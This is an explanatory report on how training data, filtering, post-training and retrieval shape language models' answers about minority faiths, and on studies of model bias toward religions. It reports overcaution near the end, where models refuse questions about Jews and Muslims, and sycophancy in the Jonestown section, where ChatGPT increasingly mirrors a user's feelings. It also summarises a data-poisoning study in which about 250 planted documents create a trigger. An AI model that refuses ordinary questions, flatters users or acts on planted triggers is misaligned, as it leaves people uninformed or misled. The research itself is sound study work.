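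Colonial missions introduced the Bible to the ancestors of many people who speak small languages. The Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua has argued that missionary Christianity and Islam amounted to cultural genocide for Indigenous peoples. Hutchinson thinks this description fits some cases but may be too strong for others, in which people blended the new religion with their own traditions. Some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep a threatened language alive. Hutchinson therefore recommends asking communities what they want, and suggests that researchers state their own religious background. Hutchinson reports living in a secular country and having no training in religious studies.

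Speakers' wishes may depend on what the software is for. Åkerman and colleagues built their corpus to speed up Bible translation. In one test, they trained a model on the Gospel of Mark and had it translate Matthew, because translators often work in that order. A villager in Papua New Guinea who follows a traditional religion might welcome software that translates medical advice and object to software that helps missionaries work faster, though both could be trained on the same verses.

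Masakhane's members wanted tools for African languages, and a US-based organisation turned them down, which is different from outsiders taking text from a small community. The Witnesses also have a fair claim, since they paid for the translations and wrote them to teach their faith, not to train software. Hutchinson's questions about consent apply to the Witnesses as much as to anyone else.

Rowe and colleagues tried to respect both interests. Two years after Masakhane's story became public, they copied *Watchtower* paragraphs from jw.org. They worked at British universities, and UK law has allowed text mining for non-commercial research since 2014. They share the corpus only with academic researchers who ask for it, partly because of the publishers' copyright terms and partly to keep Kiriol text from entering large multilingual models without consent. But they can control only their own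 copy, and general web crawls still collect pages from jw.org.

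## How does a mix of sources become a model's answer?

A *Watchtower* article goes through several stages before it can affect what a chatbot tells people about Jehovah's Witnesses. Developers copy it from the web along with other text, remove duplicates, discard text they consider poor and decide how often to repeat the rest. They then train the model, adjust how it answers and often connect it to a search engine. At each stage, one kind of source can gain more influence than the others, usually without anyone intending it.

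### Crawling

A crawler is a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and on misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites.

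The effect is visible in the FineWeb training corpora. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched them for news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, including public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, the share of these pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Most of the final jump came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, probably because they had blocked crawlers. The study applied 2025 ratings to every year, and Voice of America had just been reclassified as controlled in those ratings. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

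Nobody has made such a count for writing about religion, but the incentives are similar. Movements want strangers to read their pages and campaigners want their warnings to spread, while newspapers and academic publishers charge for access. Crawling therefore probably favours both apologetic and polemical sources over news and scholarship. Exceptions include the Witnesses, whose terms of use forbid data mining, and Reddit, which now charges AI companies for its conversations.

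### Deduplication, filtering and weighting

Developers remove duplicate pages to avoid wasting computation on them during training. FineWeb's developers did this within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in the two FineWeb corpora, and calculated that removing duplicates between crawls as well would leave 58 million. A church page that stays unchanged for ten years could therefore enter the corpus many times, while a newspaper article that soon goes behind a paywall might enter it once.

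Models learn especially well from paraphrases, which usually survive deduplication. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models recalled facts much better after training on them in varied wording. Hundreds of former members who tell similar stories in their own words may therefore influence a model more than a leaflet that appears on hundreds of websites.

Developers usually filter for quality by training a small program on examples of text they like and discarding pages that it scores poorly. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens (words and word fragments) by topic and format, and showed that filtering changes the mix. A filter that gives encyclopaedic prose high scores would probably keep a church's polished account of its beliefs and drop much of r/exjw. But one widely used filter, released in 2024 with a corpus called DCLM, was trained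 partly on popular Reddit explanations as examples of good text and might give a well-argued forum post a high score, though neither filter checks whether the text is fair.

Some developers do filter out one-sided text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian text by topic. They argued that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as gay rights, so the surviving text does not reflect a real consensus. The same argument applies to Urdu text about Ahmadis, because Pakistan bans them from preaching. But filtering by topic alone would also remove what Ahmadi institutions write in Urdu.

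Developers then choose how heavily to weight each part of the corpus. *Organize the Web* found that rebalancing topics and formats improved a model's performance on standard tests. Those tests are unlikely to include questions about small faiths, so any effect the weighting has on what a model learns about Ahmadis is probably accidental.

### A worked example of pretraining

In a simple picture of pretraining, the text about a religion is a mixture of sources, and the model estimates what kind of writer produced a passage before it predicts the next word. The figures below are for an invented religion and the sentence "The group's leaders are ___". Each kind of source's share of the text is multiplied by the chance that such a writer would choose "controlling".

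| Source | Share of text | Chance of "controlling" | Result | Share after a scholarly prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former members | 60% | 0.50 | 0.300 | 5% | 0.025 |
| The religion's own publications | 20% | 0.02 | 0.004 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Critics | 10% | 0.30 | 0.030 | 5% | 0.015 |
| Scholars | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 85% | 0.043 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.339 | 100% | 0.084 |

With no other clue, the model gives "controlling" a probability of about one in three. If the user starts with "Sociologists of religion have described the group's leaders as", the probability falls to about one in twelve. The model adjusts the shares because the wording is evidence about who is writing, not because the model has learned anything new. For the scholars' share to rise from 10 to 85 per cent, a scholar would have to be about 100 times as likely as a former member, and 17 times as likely as a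 critic, to write that opening.

An early word can also influence the rest of the answer. Once the model has written "controlling", the probability that the voice is a former member's rises from 60 to 88 per cent (0.300 divided by 0.339), so the following words are likely to be a former member's too. A user's question can have the same effect if it contains the word, as in "Why are the leaders so controlling?"

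This picture leaves a lot out. A real model does not store four separate voices, and it may apply what it has learned about one "cult" to another. Scholars also write "controlling" when they quote critics, so a word's frequency is a poor measure of what an author believes. The sums also don't account for differences in how well the model has learned each source, or for whether a statement is true.

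### Frequency and recall

The mix in a model's answer depends on each kind of source's share of the text, but what the model retains also depends on how much text there is. By 2023, researchers had shown that models answer questions more accurately when more training documents mention the subject. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. The number of published works per topic ranged from fewer than 50 to millions.

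For 16 models of known size, the number of works on a topic and the size of the model together explained 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, a topic with ten times as many works scored roughly 8 points higher. Within Meta's Llama family, a model ten times as large scored about 22 points higher. Larger models should therefore contain more information about small faiths, though reproducing a book's title and author is a different task from describing a religion fairly. The number of published works is also only an indirect measure of how often a topic appears in training text.

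Models easily forget facts that rarely appear in their training text. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) at regular intervals and found that it kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining. *Facts in Stats* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into the training text, and the model gradually forgot them unless they appeared again. A model trained on one monograph about auditing early in training might retain little of it, while new posts about Xenu would keep reinforcing that story.

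Smith and colleagues also cite research on "overshadowing", in which common facts block a model's recall of related but rarer ones. The Community of Christ, for example, shares its early history with the Latter-day Saints but, unlike them, ordains women. A model asked about its priesthood might wrongly give the Latter-day Saints' much better-known rule.

### Truth and reliability in training

Pretraining filters out some errors better than others. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0 per cent when the errors were random. This fell to 48.8 per cent when the errors followed a consistent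 false rule, and no model in the main experiment preferred the truth under that condition. Consistency does not always protect an error, however, as training did favour the correct solution over one false rule of a different kind.

If the result carries over to ordinary text, a model would more readily learn to discount a founding date that many pages get wrong in different ways than the forged story that a Russian envoy invented the Bahá'í religion, which Iranian writers repeat in much the same form. Large models are also trained on history that contradicts the forgery, while Krestnikov's small models had no equivalent. But further training does not steadily improve a model's ability to recognise surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models moved back and forth between what was true and what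 sounded true.

Models can learn to give one source more weight than another, at least in an artificial setting. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave historical figures made-up names and put a random tag before each definition. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the other training examples, while those with another tag never did. When they later trained the model on new definitions, it learned more from those with the reliable tag.

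The effect was small. In one test the model learned even better from definitions with a tag it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain. Real websites are also right about some things and wrong about others. To learn that a forum is reliable about a small religion, a model would need other texts that confirm what the forum's users write, and those are often missing.

A small number of documents can sometimes teach a model an association. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents could link an artificial trigger to a strange response in models of very different sizes. Nothing else in the training text competed with that link. "Scientology" appears in a vast number of documents that disagree with one another, so 250 hostile pages would probably make little difference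 to what a model says about it. The same number of pages might matter for a group that hardly anyone else has written about.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) shows, through experiments with 1,320 unusual texts, that a model can wrongly apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. If most of a model's training data about a tiny group concerned one scandal, the model might bring up the scandal in an answer about the group's festivals.

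### Post-training

Later training (post-training) can change how a model expresses what it learned, but research on politics suggests that much of the original slant remains. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three open models and used other language models to classify it. They found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, with the greatest imbalance in the example answers used for post-training. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the text correlated with those in the models' answers at 0.88. The correlation was present in most models before post-training and persisted afterwards.

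Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation cannot prove that the text caused the answers. But the method would work for religion if researchers compared the mix of sources on each faith with how favourably the model describes it.

Post-training may also affect praise and accusations differently. *Do language models favor their home countries?* gave models false statements about world leaders, some flattering and some damaging. OpenAI's model agreed with the damaging ones much less often, and the Chinese model DeepSeek suppressed damaging statements about Xi Jinping and Emmanuel Macron. The study attributes this to guardrails, the rules developers impose on a model's answers. If guardrails work the same way for religions, a chatbot would be more likely to reject a false claim that Bahá'ís are spies than an inflated membership figure.

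Outsiders can rarely tell which stage of development produced a difference between two finished chatbots. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's home region influences its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its moderation policies all at once.

### Retrieval and the sites chatbots cite

When a chatbot searches the web, a few pages can outweigh much of what it learned in training. Li and colleagues gave models state media articles about territorial disputes and found that the models' answers moved towards the claims of the country that had published them. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreigners. A chatbot that retrieved an English report from Iranian state media might therefore adopt some of its account of the Bahá'ís.

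Legal arrangements partly determine which pages a chatbot finds. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a test of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 news questions from six BBC services, five of which do not publish in English. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other source overall, and it was among the top three for every service. For questions in Hindi, they cited it more than any Hindi news outlet. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models almost never cited it, probably because the BBC restricts crawlers and some companies comply.

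All the questions came from computers in the United States, which may have favoured English sources, and the companies have since released newer models. If the pattern also holds for religion, a user who asks about Ahmadis in Urdu may get an answer taken from English Wikipedia. That would reduce the influence of Urdu polemic and make disputes among Wikipedia's editors more important, such as the long one over Scientology.

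Stanford HAI gives no figure for Reddit. Marketing firms that track chatbots' citations ranked Reddit among the most cited sites for several services in 2025, but the rankings changed within months and were not specific to religion. Nobody appears to have counted how often chatbots cite r/exjw, jw.org or a scholar's article when users ask about Jehovah's Witnesses.

Good search results do not guarantee a good answer to a loaded question. When the Stanford researchers added a small false detail to their American and Canadian questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19 per cent, while Grok 4's was 70 per cent. A user who asks when the Bahá'ís began spying for Israel is also assuming something false, but the error is larger.

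### How models weigh the pages they find

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a different figure. They measured how far each model moved its answer towards the new figure. The models moved almost as far for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were no better at favouring reliable sites, but asking a model to rate the source first did help.

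In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and places, attributed to invented sources. Eleven models preferred both government bodies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the two are compatible if models can recognise kinds of source without being able to tell a good newspaper from a bad one.

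A preference for government sources is a poor guide to a faith that a government persecutes, because it would favour an Iranian ministry's account over a Bahá'í prisoner's. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference. Five forum posts that repeat one rumour might outweigh a court record, and a model might treat five reports of the same official speech as five separate confirmations.

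Religious belief may also affect how credible a model finds a source. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) told six models about two villagers who forecast the level of a river. One had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. The villagers then explained other events, for example by attributing a fever to the goat pens or to spirits. Five of the models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher on a 100-point scale when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spiritual explanations, the difference was less than 6 points.

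That seems reasonable, since a Latter-day Saint historian who is reliable about dates is not thereby an authority on whether an angel visited Joseph Smith. But Guan also found that the better forecaster's advantage on natural explanations shrank by 5 to 18 points when he credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post. If models treated the historian the same way, they might trust the dates less because of the historian's faith. In two of the models, a forecaster who relied on vague intuition lost about as much of this advantage or more, so the lack of a method that anyone could check may matter more than the religious belief.

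### Tracing an answer to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with the model's entire training text. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose training text the Allen Institute for AI has published. The largest model's training text contains 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training text, and keeps those least likely to match by chance. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance, all within about five seconds.

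A match proves that the words were in the training text, but not that the model took them from the matched document, and Liu and colleagues warn users against that inference. The same phrase, such as "cut off from their families", might appear in a forum post, a newspaper and a court judgment.

OLMoTrace can also miss the real source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source. Chatbots often paraphrase, so OLMoTrace would probably miss many of the texts behind an answer about Scientology.

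Influence functions come closer to identifying causes by estimating how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had been given more or less weight in training. This requires calculating how each document would alter the model's parameters, which Liu and colleagues consider impractical for trillions of tokens. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they searched only a sample of the training text.

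The most direct way to test a text's influence is to train a model on it and see what changes. Li and colleagues cite work by Waight and others, who found media coordinated by the Chinese state in training corpora. When Waight's team trained models further on this media, the models became more favourable to the Chinese government.

Nobody appears to have used any of these methods to trace answers about a religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) measured how commercial models respond to users considering conversion, but analyzed only the answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (2025) came closer by examining whether prompts about religion and prompts about violence activate the same internal features of a model, and by collecting the texts that activate those features most strongly. Those texts indicate what a feature responds to, but not which training documents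 led to that response.

OLMoTrace is free to use, so a researcher could ask OLMo about shunning and list the websites whose wording matches its answer. To find out whether r/exjw caused that answer, they would have to train a second copy of OLMo without the forum's text and ask it the same question.

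## What do current models say about minority faiths?

Researchers who cannot see a company's training data can still question its models. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (May 2026), Brett Israelsen of Brigham Young University and five co-authors asked 20 models what they thought about changing from one religion to another. The groups they asked about included Jehovah's Witnesses, Latter-day Saints and Bahá'ís, but not Scientologists or Ahmadis.

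The study is one of several by the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). The universities involved have religious affiliations, according to the Jesuit magazine America (2026): Baylor is Baptist, Notre Dame is Catholic, Yeshiva is Jewish, and Brigham Young belongs to the Latter-day Saint church.

### How the conversion test worked

In each question, an imaginary user said they had belonged to one religion "for my entire life" but now felt drawn to another, and asked what the model thought. Israelsen and colleagues used 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, which made 182 possible conversions from one to another. Twenty models answered a question about each conversion, giving 3,640 answers. The models came from American, European and Chinese companies and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They had no information about the user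 beyond the question.

One of the models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, then scored every answer on a scale from 1 (strongly discouraged the conversion) to 7 (strongly encouraged it), with 4 as neutral.

The researchers calculated a "directional preference" for each religion as the average score of answers about joining it minus the average score of answers about leaving it. For example, a study might cover a small church and three other religions. If followers of the other three ask a model about joining the church and its answers score 2, 3 and 4, the average is 3. If members of the church ask about leaving for each of the other three and the answers score 4, 5 and 6, the average is 5. The directional preference is then 3 minus 5, or −2, which means the model encourages leaving the church more than joining it. If all the answers scored 3, the model would discourage everyone from switching, but the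 directional preference would be 0.

The measure is relative. An answer to a Catholic who wants to become a Bahá'í counts once towards leaving Catholicism and once towards joining the Bahá'í Faith, so each model's 14 preferences must add up to zero. A model therefore can't favour some religions without disfavouring others, and a slightly negative score may mean only that the model favoured other religions more.

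### Which faiths the models favoured

All 20 models disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses and favoured Catholicism, the only two affiliations on which they were unanimous. On average, Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the highest directional preferences, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest. *America* reported that Latter-day Saints were "somewhat disfavored". The consortium's announcement, Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), reports the results for Witnesses and Catholics as true of "nearly every model", but it describes tests of 14 models rather than 20.

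According to the consortium's online dashboard, about 47% of answers to people who wanted to become Witnesses were discouraging, compared with about 8% for the average faith. One news report put encouraging answers at about 3%, which would leave roughly half the answers to would-be Witnesses neutral.

Bahá'ís did well on average but not with every model. Baylor University lists them with Jehovah's Witnesses and Hindus as groups that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, treated negatively. The average is more misleading for Buddhism. Its overall score was close to zero, or neutral, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it.

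A model can also be even-handed in general and harsh towards one group. Of the six models that Israelsen and colleagues examined most closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the various religions most evenly. Claude models also tended to be cautious about any conversion, whereas all the others tended to encourage it. Yet the study's published sample of 28 answers includes four with the lowest possible score, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to people who wanted to become Jehovah's Witnesses.

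David Wingate, the Brigham Young computer scientist who leads the consortium's academic work, offered an explanation that he called a hunch in a podcast interview with Sinai and Synapses. He suspects that the models learned from a lot of negative online commentary about Witnesses, and that the AI companies, which had noticed and corrected early models' hostility to Jews and Muslims, did not do the same here.

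The amount of criticism can't fully explain which faiths the models favour. Former Latter-day Saints run one of the largest ex-member forums on Reddit, yet the models disfavoured their old church only somewhat. Catholicism has had decades of bad press over sexual abuse, yet every model favoured it. Both churches also have many sympathetic writers in English, which fits the idea that the mix of sources matters more than the amount of criticism. But the models differed a good deal, even though they probably learned from much of the same web text. Israelsen and colleagues take this as a sign that later training plays a large part.

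### Why agnosticism came both first and near last

News reports of this research seem to contradict each other about agnosticism. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* lists agnosticism, atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses as targets of negative bias, but Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026) reports that agnosticism had the highest endorsement rate of all.

| Affiliation | Reported endorsement rate |
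|---|---|
| Agnosticism | 70% |
| Bahá'í Faith | 63% |
| Catholicism | 61% |
| Evangelical Protestantism | 33% |
| Sunni Islam | 32% |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 3.1% |

Both reports can be right, because an endorsement rate appears to cover only answers about joining. Israelsen and colleagues found that models supported people who wanted to become atheists or agnostics, and also those who wanted to stop being either. For example, if answers about becoming an agnostic average 5.0 and answers about giving up agnosticism average 5.5, the directional preference (joining minus leaving) is −0.5, which counts as disfavouring agnosticism. If answers about becoming a Catholic average 4.9 and answers about leaving the Catholic Church average 4.0, Catholicism scores +0.9, even though the model was slightly less encouraging about becoming a Catholic than about becoming an agnostic.

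Agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses are both "disfavoured", but in different ways. Models encourage an agnostic who is drawn to a religion, and they also encourage a believer who is drawn to agnosticism. They often give a would-be Witness a list of dangers, and they usually support a Witness who wants to leave. In the study's odds ratios, atheism follows a similar pattern to agnosticism. Compared with Catholicism, the odds of support for joining were 17 per cent lower for atheism and 67 per cent lower for Jehovah's Witnesses, while the odds of support for leaving were 103 per cent higher for atheism and 58 per cent higher for Witnesses. Atheism's low ranking therefore comes mostly from the answers about leaving it.

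These odds and the endorsement rates must come from different counts. If 61 per cent of answers endorsed becoming a Catholic, odds 67 per cent lower would mean an endorsement rate of about 34 per cent for Witnesses, more than ten times the reported 3.1 per cent. The endorsement rates are easier to understand, but they leave out half of what the researchers measured.

### Traces of sources in the answers

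The published answers give some idea of whose writing the models rely on. GPT 5.4 advised a Protestant who felt drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses to read the Witnesses' own materials, mainstream Christian critiques, neutral academic overviews and former members' testimonies. These are apologetic, polemical, scholarly and ex-member sources, respectively. The model also warned of "information control", a phrase that Steven Hassan and other anti-cult writers use.

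The same model was far less demanding with a Protestant who felt drawn to Orthodox Christianity, an extra example from outside the 14 affiliations. It recommended two books by the Orthodox bishop Kallistos Ware and a conversation with an Orthodox priest. It offered to list Protestant objections but did not suggest talking to anyone who had left Orthodoxy. The would-be Witness got the better reading list, and the would-be Orthodox Christian would have benefited from a similar one. GPT 5.4 scored its own answer to the would-be Witness 2 and its answer to the would-be Orthodox Christian 5.

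When a Buddhist asked about becoming a Catholic, Grok 4.20 recommended reading the work of converts and suggested that a lasting attraction might be what Christians call grace. When a Catholic asked about becoming a Buddhist, it replied that Catholics can meditate without leaving their church, and warned against "spiritual tourism". In these examples, the models referred a prospective Catholic to converts but a prospective Jehovah's Witness to former members.

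Claude Sonnet 4.6's four lowest-scoring answers contained much the same material, whether the user was a Protestant, a Jew, an agnostic or a Buddhist. Each mentioned predictions of the end of the world for 1914, 1925 and 1975, the loss of family through shunning, and the organisation's control over its members. Critics, scholars and former members have all written about these subjects, so the list alone cannot identify the source. One sentence does recognisably draw on former members, citing what they "consistently report" about the psychological harm of leaving. The answer does not mention that the former members who write online may not be typical.

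Other models were milder about Jehovah's Witnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Bahá'í to read the Witnesses' literature and attend a meeting at a Kingdom Hall, their place of worship. DeepSeek Chat v3.1 told a Catholic that the two religions differ over God and Jesus, and wished the user peace on whichever path they chose.

The models' answers about Latter-day Saints varied even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised an agnostic to investigate polygamy, the archaeology of the Book of Mormon and the former ban on Black priests, and to talk to both devoted members and thoughtful former ones. Polygamy is among the most common complaints on r/exmormon, though historians and the church have written about it too. DeepSeek answered the same question in the voice of a believer. It wrote that "we believe in continuing revelation" and that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user to learn more, then suggested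 praying, reading the Book of Mormon and talking with missionaries.

DeepSeek's answer reads like a missionary leaflet and probably draws partly on text of that kind. But it also called church members "Mormons", a name their leaders now discourage, so the model may have been imitating older text or mixing several sources. GPT 5.4 gave DeepSeek's answer a 7 and Claude's a 3. A user would learn hardly anything about the church's critics from DeepSeek's answer. Claude's answer would give them a fair list of topics to look into, but little idea of why people find the faith convincing.

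Gemini 3.1 Pro used Bahá'í ideas to support both joining and leaving the religion. In answer to a Hindu, it wrote that Bahá'í teachings would "beautifully expand upon" truths the user already knew, which is close to the Bahá'í belief that each divine messenger adds to what earlier ones taught. When a Bahá'í wanted to become a Buddhist, it cited the Bahá'í principle of the independent investigation of truth as a reason to go ahead. Both answers received a 7. Devotional text in the training data may therefore give a model a religion's vocabulary without biasing its answers toward that religion.

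Israelsen and colleagues chose several of these examples for their sharp contrast, so the examples can't show how often models recommend each kind of source. To measure that, researchers could take the full set of 260 answers about joining each affiliation, 13 from each of the 20 models, and count how many recommend former members, clergy, official literature or scholarship. If the models recommended former members in 150 answers about Witnesses and 5 about Catholics, that would be much better evidence of uneven sourcing than a few quotations.

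### How far to trust the scores

Six people scored a sample of 28 answers to check GPT 5.4's scoring. They agreed closely with one another and fairly closely with the model, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The model was within one point of the human consensus in 88 per cent of comparisons. The researchers had picked four answers for each of the seven scores, which makes high agreement easier to achieve than with a sample of mostly middling answers.

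GPT 5.4 also gave more extreme scores than the human raters. The four answers it scored 2 averaged about 3.1 from people, and the four it scored 6 averaged about 5.1. Israelsen and colleagues call answers that score 1, 2, 6 or 7 "strong responses". They report that for most of the six models they examined closely, at least a tenth of the answers about Jehovah's Witnesses were strong responses. In the sample, 16 answers count as strong by GPT 5.4's scores, but only eight or nine do by the human averages, so the published rates are probably too high. Some answers about Witnesses were still clearly harsh, since the human raters gave Claude's four an average of about 1.2.

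The paper's account of Gemini is inconsistent. It states that GPT 5.4 found Gemini's answers more encouraging than people did, then explains why GPT 5.4 would find them less encouraging. The sample supports the first statement. For instance, people rated Gemini's answer to the Hindu 5.7, while GPT 5.4 rated it 7. If GPT 5.4 overrates Gemini's answers about joining and leaving by the same amount, the error would not affect the directional preferences, but it would still make Gemini seem more supportive of conversion than it is.

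GPT 5.4 had instructions to evaluate answers "for bias" and judge whether they showed favouritism. A model looking for favouritism may find more of it than one that only judges how encouraging an answer is. The human raters also had bias in mind, so their agreement with GPT 5.4 does not rule this out. Researchers could test this by removing the word "bias" from the instructions and having another model score the same answers.

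The questions cover a narrow situation in which a user, such as a lifelong Catholic who wants to become a Witness, asks for advice about a major decision. Someone who asks what Witnesses believe about blood might get a much more neutral answer. The researchers varied the wording for three models and four affiliations, for example by having the user say "I have decided" or mention a supportive family. The scores changed, but the affiliations kept roughly the same relative positions. All the questions were in English, so the results don't show how the models would answer a Bahá'í asking in Persian or a Witness asking in Twi. No one measured whether the answers changed a real person's mind.

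The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Five of the six are at Brigham Young University. The sixth, Josh Coates, works for the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which publishes material on Latter-day Saint history and supported the consortium in kind. The host of the Sinai and Synapses interview said the idea for the consortium came from the Latter-day Saint church. One of the church's apostles gave the keynote speech at the consortium's launch. The church would like AI models to speak more respectfully about religion, and a finding of bias supports that case.

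However, the clearest result concerns a rival religion with no university in the consortium. The researchers also published their question, scoring instructions and many of the answers, so others can repeat the test. The claims in the paper are more cautious than those in the publicity. Israelsen and colleagues take no position on whether the differences amount to bias, since some religions demand more of converts than others, but Wingate calls the uneven treatment of Witnesses unfair. That judgement depends partly on whether the warnings are accurate, which a score for encouragement cannot measure.

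### Facts and omissions

The consortium has also tested successive models on 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine, and presented the results in slides for an interfaith meeting in June 2026 (CEFE-AI, 2026). Accuracy did not rise steadily, and the presenters wrote "What happened?!?!" beside one change on their chart. A newer model may therefore answer questions about a small religion less accurately than an older one, even if it is better at mathematics or programming. The presenters invited other religions to contribute questions, which would be needed to test whether accuracy is also uneven for Bahá'ís or Witnesses.

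Another of the consortium's studies, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), asked 27 models 150 questions that did not mention religion, on subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty. An answer got full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, so the word "prayer" was enough. Axios reported that models mentioned religion in 5 to 16 per cent of answers, depending on the topic, whereas Americans in a survey expected a mention 45 to 59 per cent of the time.

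The gap is partly due to how Wingate and colleagues built the test. They started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most, so the figures exaggerate the difference for everyday questions. The test also gave the same mark for mentioning a rabbi, a bishop or a Bahá'í assembly, so it can't show whether models mention small faiths less often than large ones. It does suggest that models seldom bring up religion unless asked. If so, most of what chatbot users read about Witnesses or Bahá'ís will be in answers to questions that name them.

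### Conversations about Jonestown

Researchers who know one movement well have tried less formal tests. Rebecca Moore, a scholar of religion who lost two sisters at Jonestown, helps run Alternative Considerations, a large online archive about the settlement and the Peoples Temple, the church that founded it. In 2024 she had two people ask four AI systems about Jonestown and the CIA, and their results differed. Another contributor, Shannon Howard, questioned ChatGPT and thought some of its answers drew on her podcast about Jonestown.

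Moore describes two further trials from 2025 in the jonestown report's *Artificial Intelligence Depictions of Jonestown* (2025). Danielle Redifer told ChatGPT how she felt about the people who had lived and died at Jonestown. Its replies became more and more sympathetic and described individual residents warmly, and it responded as if it were her friend and counsellor. Casey Strain asked blunt factual questions and got critical answers about life in the settlement.

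When Strain pressed for details, ChatGPT got important ones wrong. It said that Tim Stoen, a lawyer who left the Peoples Temple and became one of its leading opponents, had died in 1977, although he was still alive in 2025. It also said that his son John Victor had gone missing, when the boy had died at Jonestown. It listed only Wikipedia and the online Encyclopaedia Britannica as sources. Strain pointed out that it had left out Alternative Considerations, which holds many of the original documents.

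These were single conversations with systems that have since changed, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. They do suggest that a model's account of a community can differ between conversations. The conversion study was not designed to detect this, because Israelsen and colleagues gave each model one question from a stranger. Redifer and Strain talked to ChatGPT at length and got very different accounts of the same community. Someone who writes angrily about Jehovah's Witnesses might likewise get an angrier answer than someone who mentions a kind Witness grandmother. Researchers could test this by asking the same factual question after a friendly, a hostile and a neutral opening.

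### Earlier tests of larger religions

Researchers first noticed religious bias in language models from what the models wrote about Muslims. In 2021, Abubakar Abid and others had GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, complete sentences that began with two Muslims walking into a place. In 66 per cent of cases, the completion involved violence, such as terrorism or assault, compared with 5 to 15 per cent when the sentences named Christians, Jews, Buddhists or other groups instead. GPT-3 mostly continued text and had little of the later training that modern chatbots receive, so the result may not apply to them. But a 2022 study found that bias could return in corrected models when a prompt used common Muslim names instead of the word "Muslim".

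Companies' corrections sometimes had side effects. *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and Paoli, 2024) asked models which emotions followers of different religions would feel in various situations. The models gave the most nuanced answers about the main religions of America and Europe, and stereotyped Hindus and Buddhists. They refused to answer about Jews and Muslims far more often than about other groups, which avoided insults but gave users no information.

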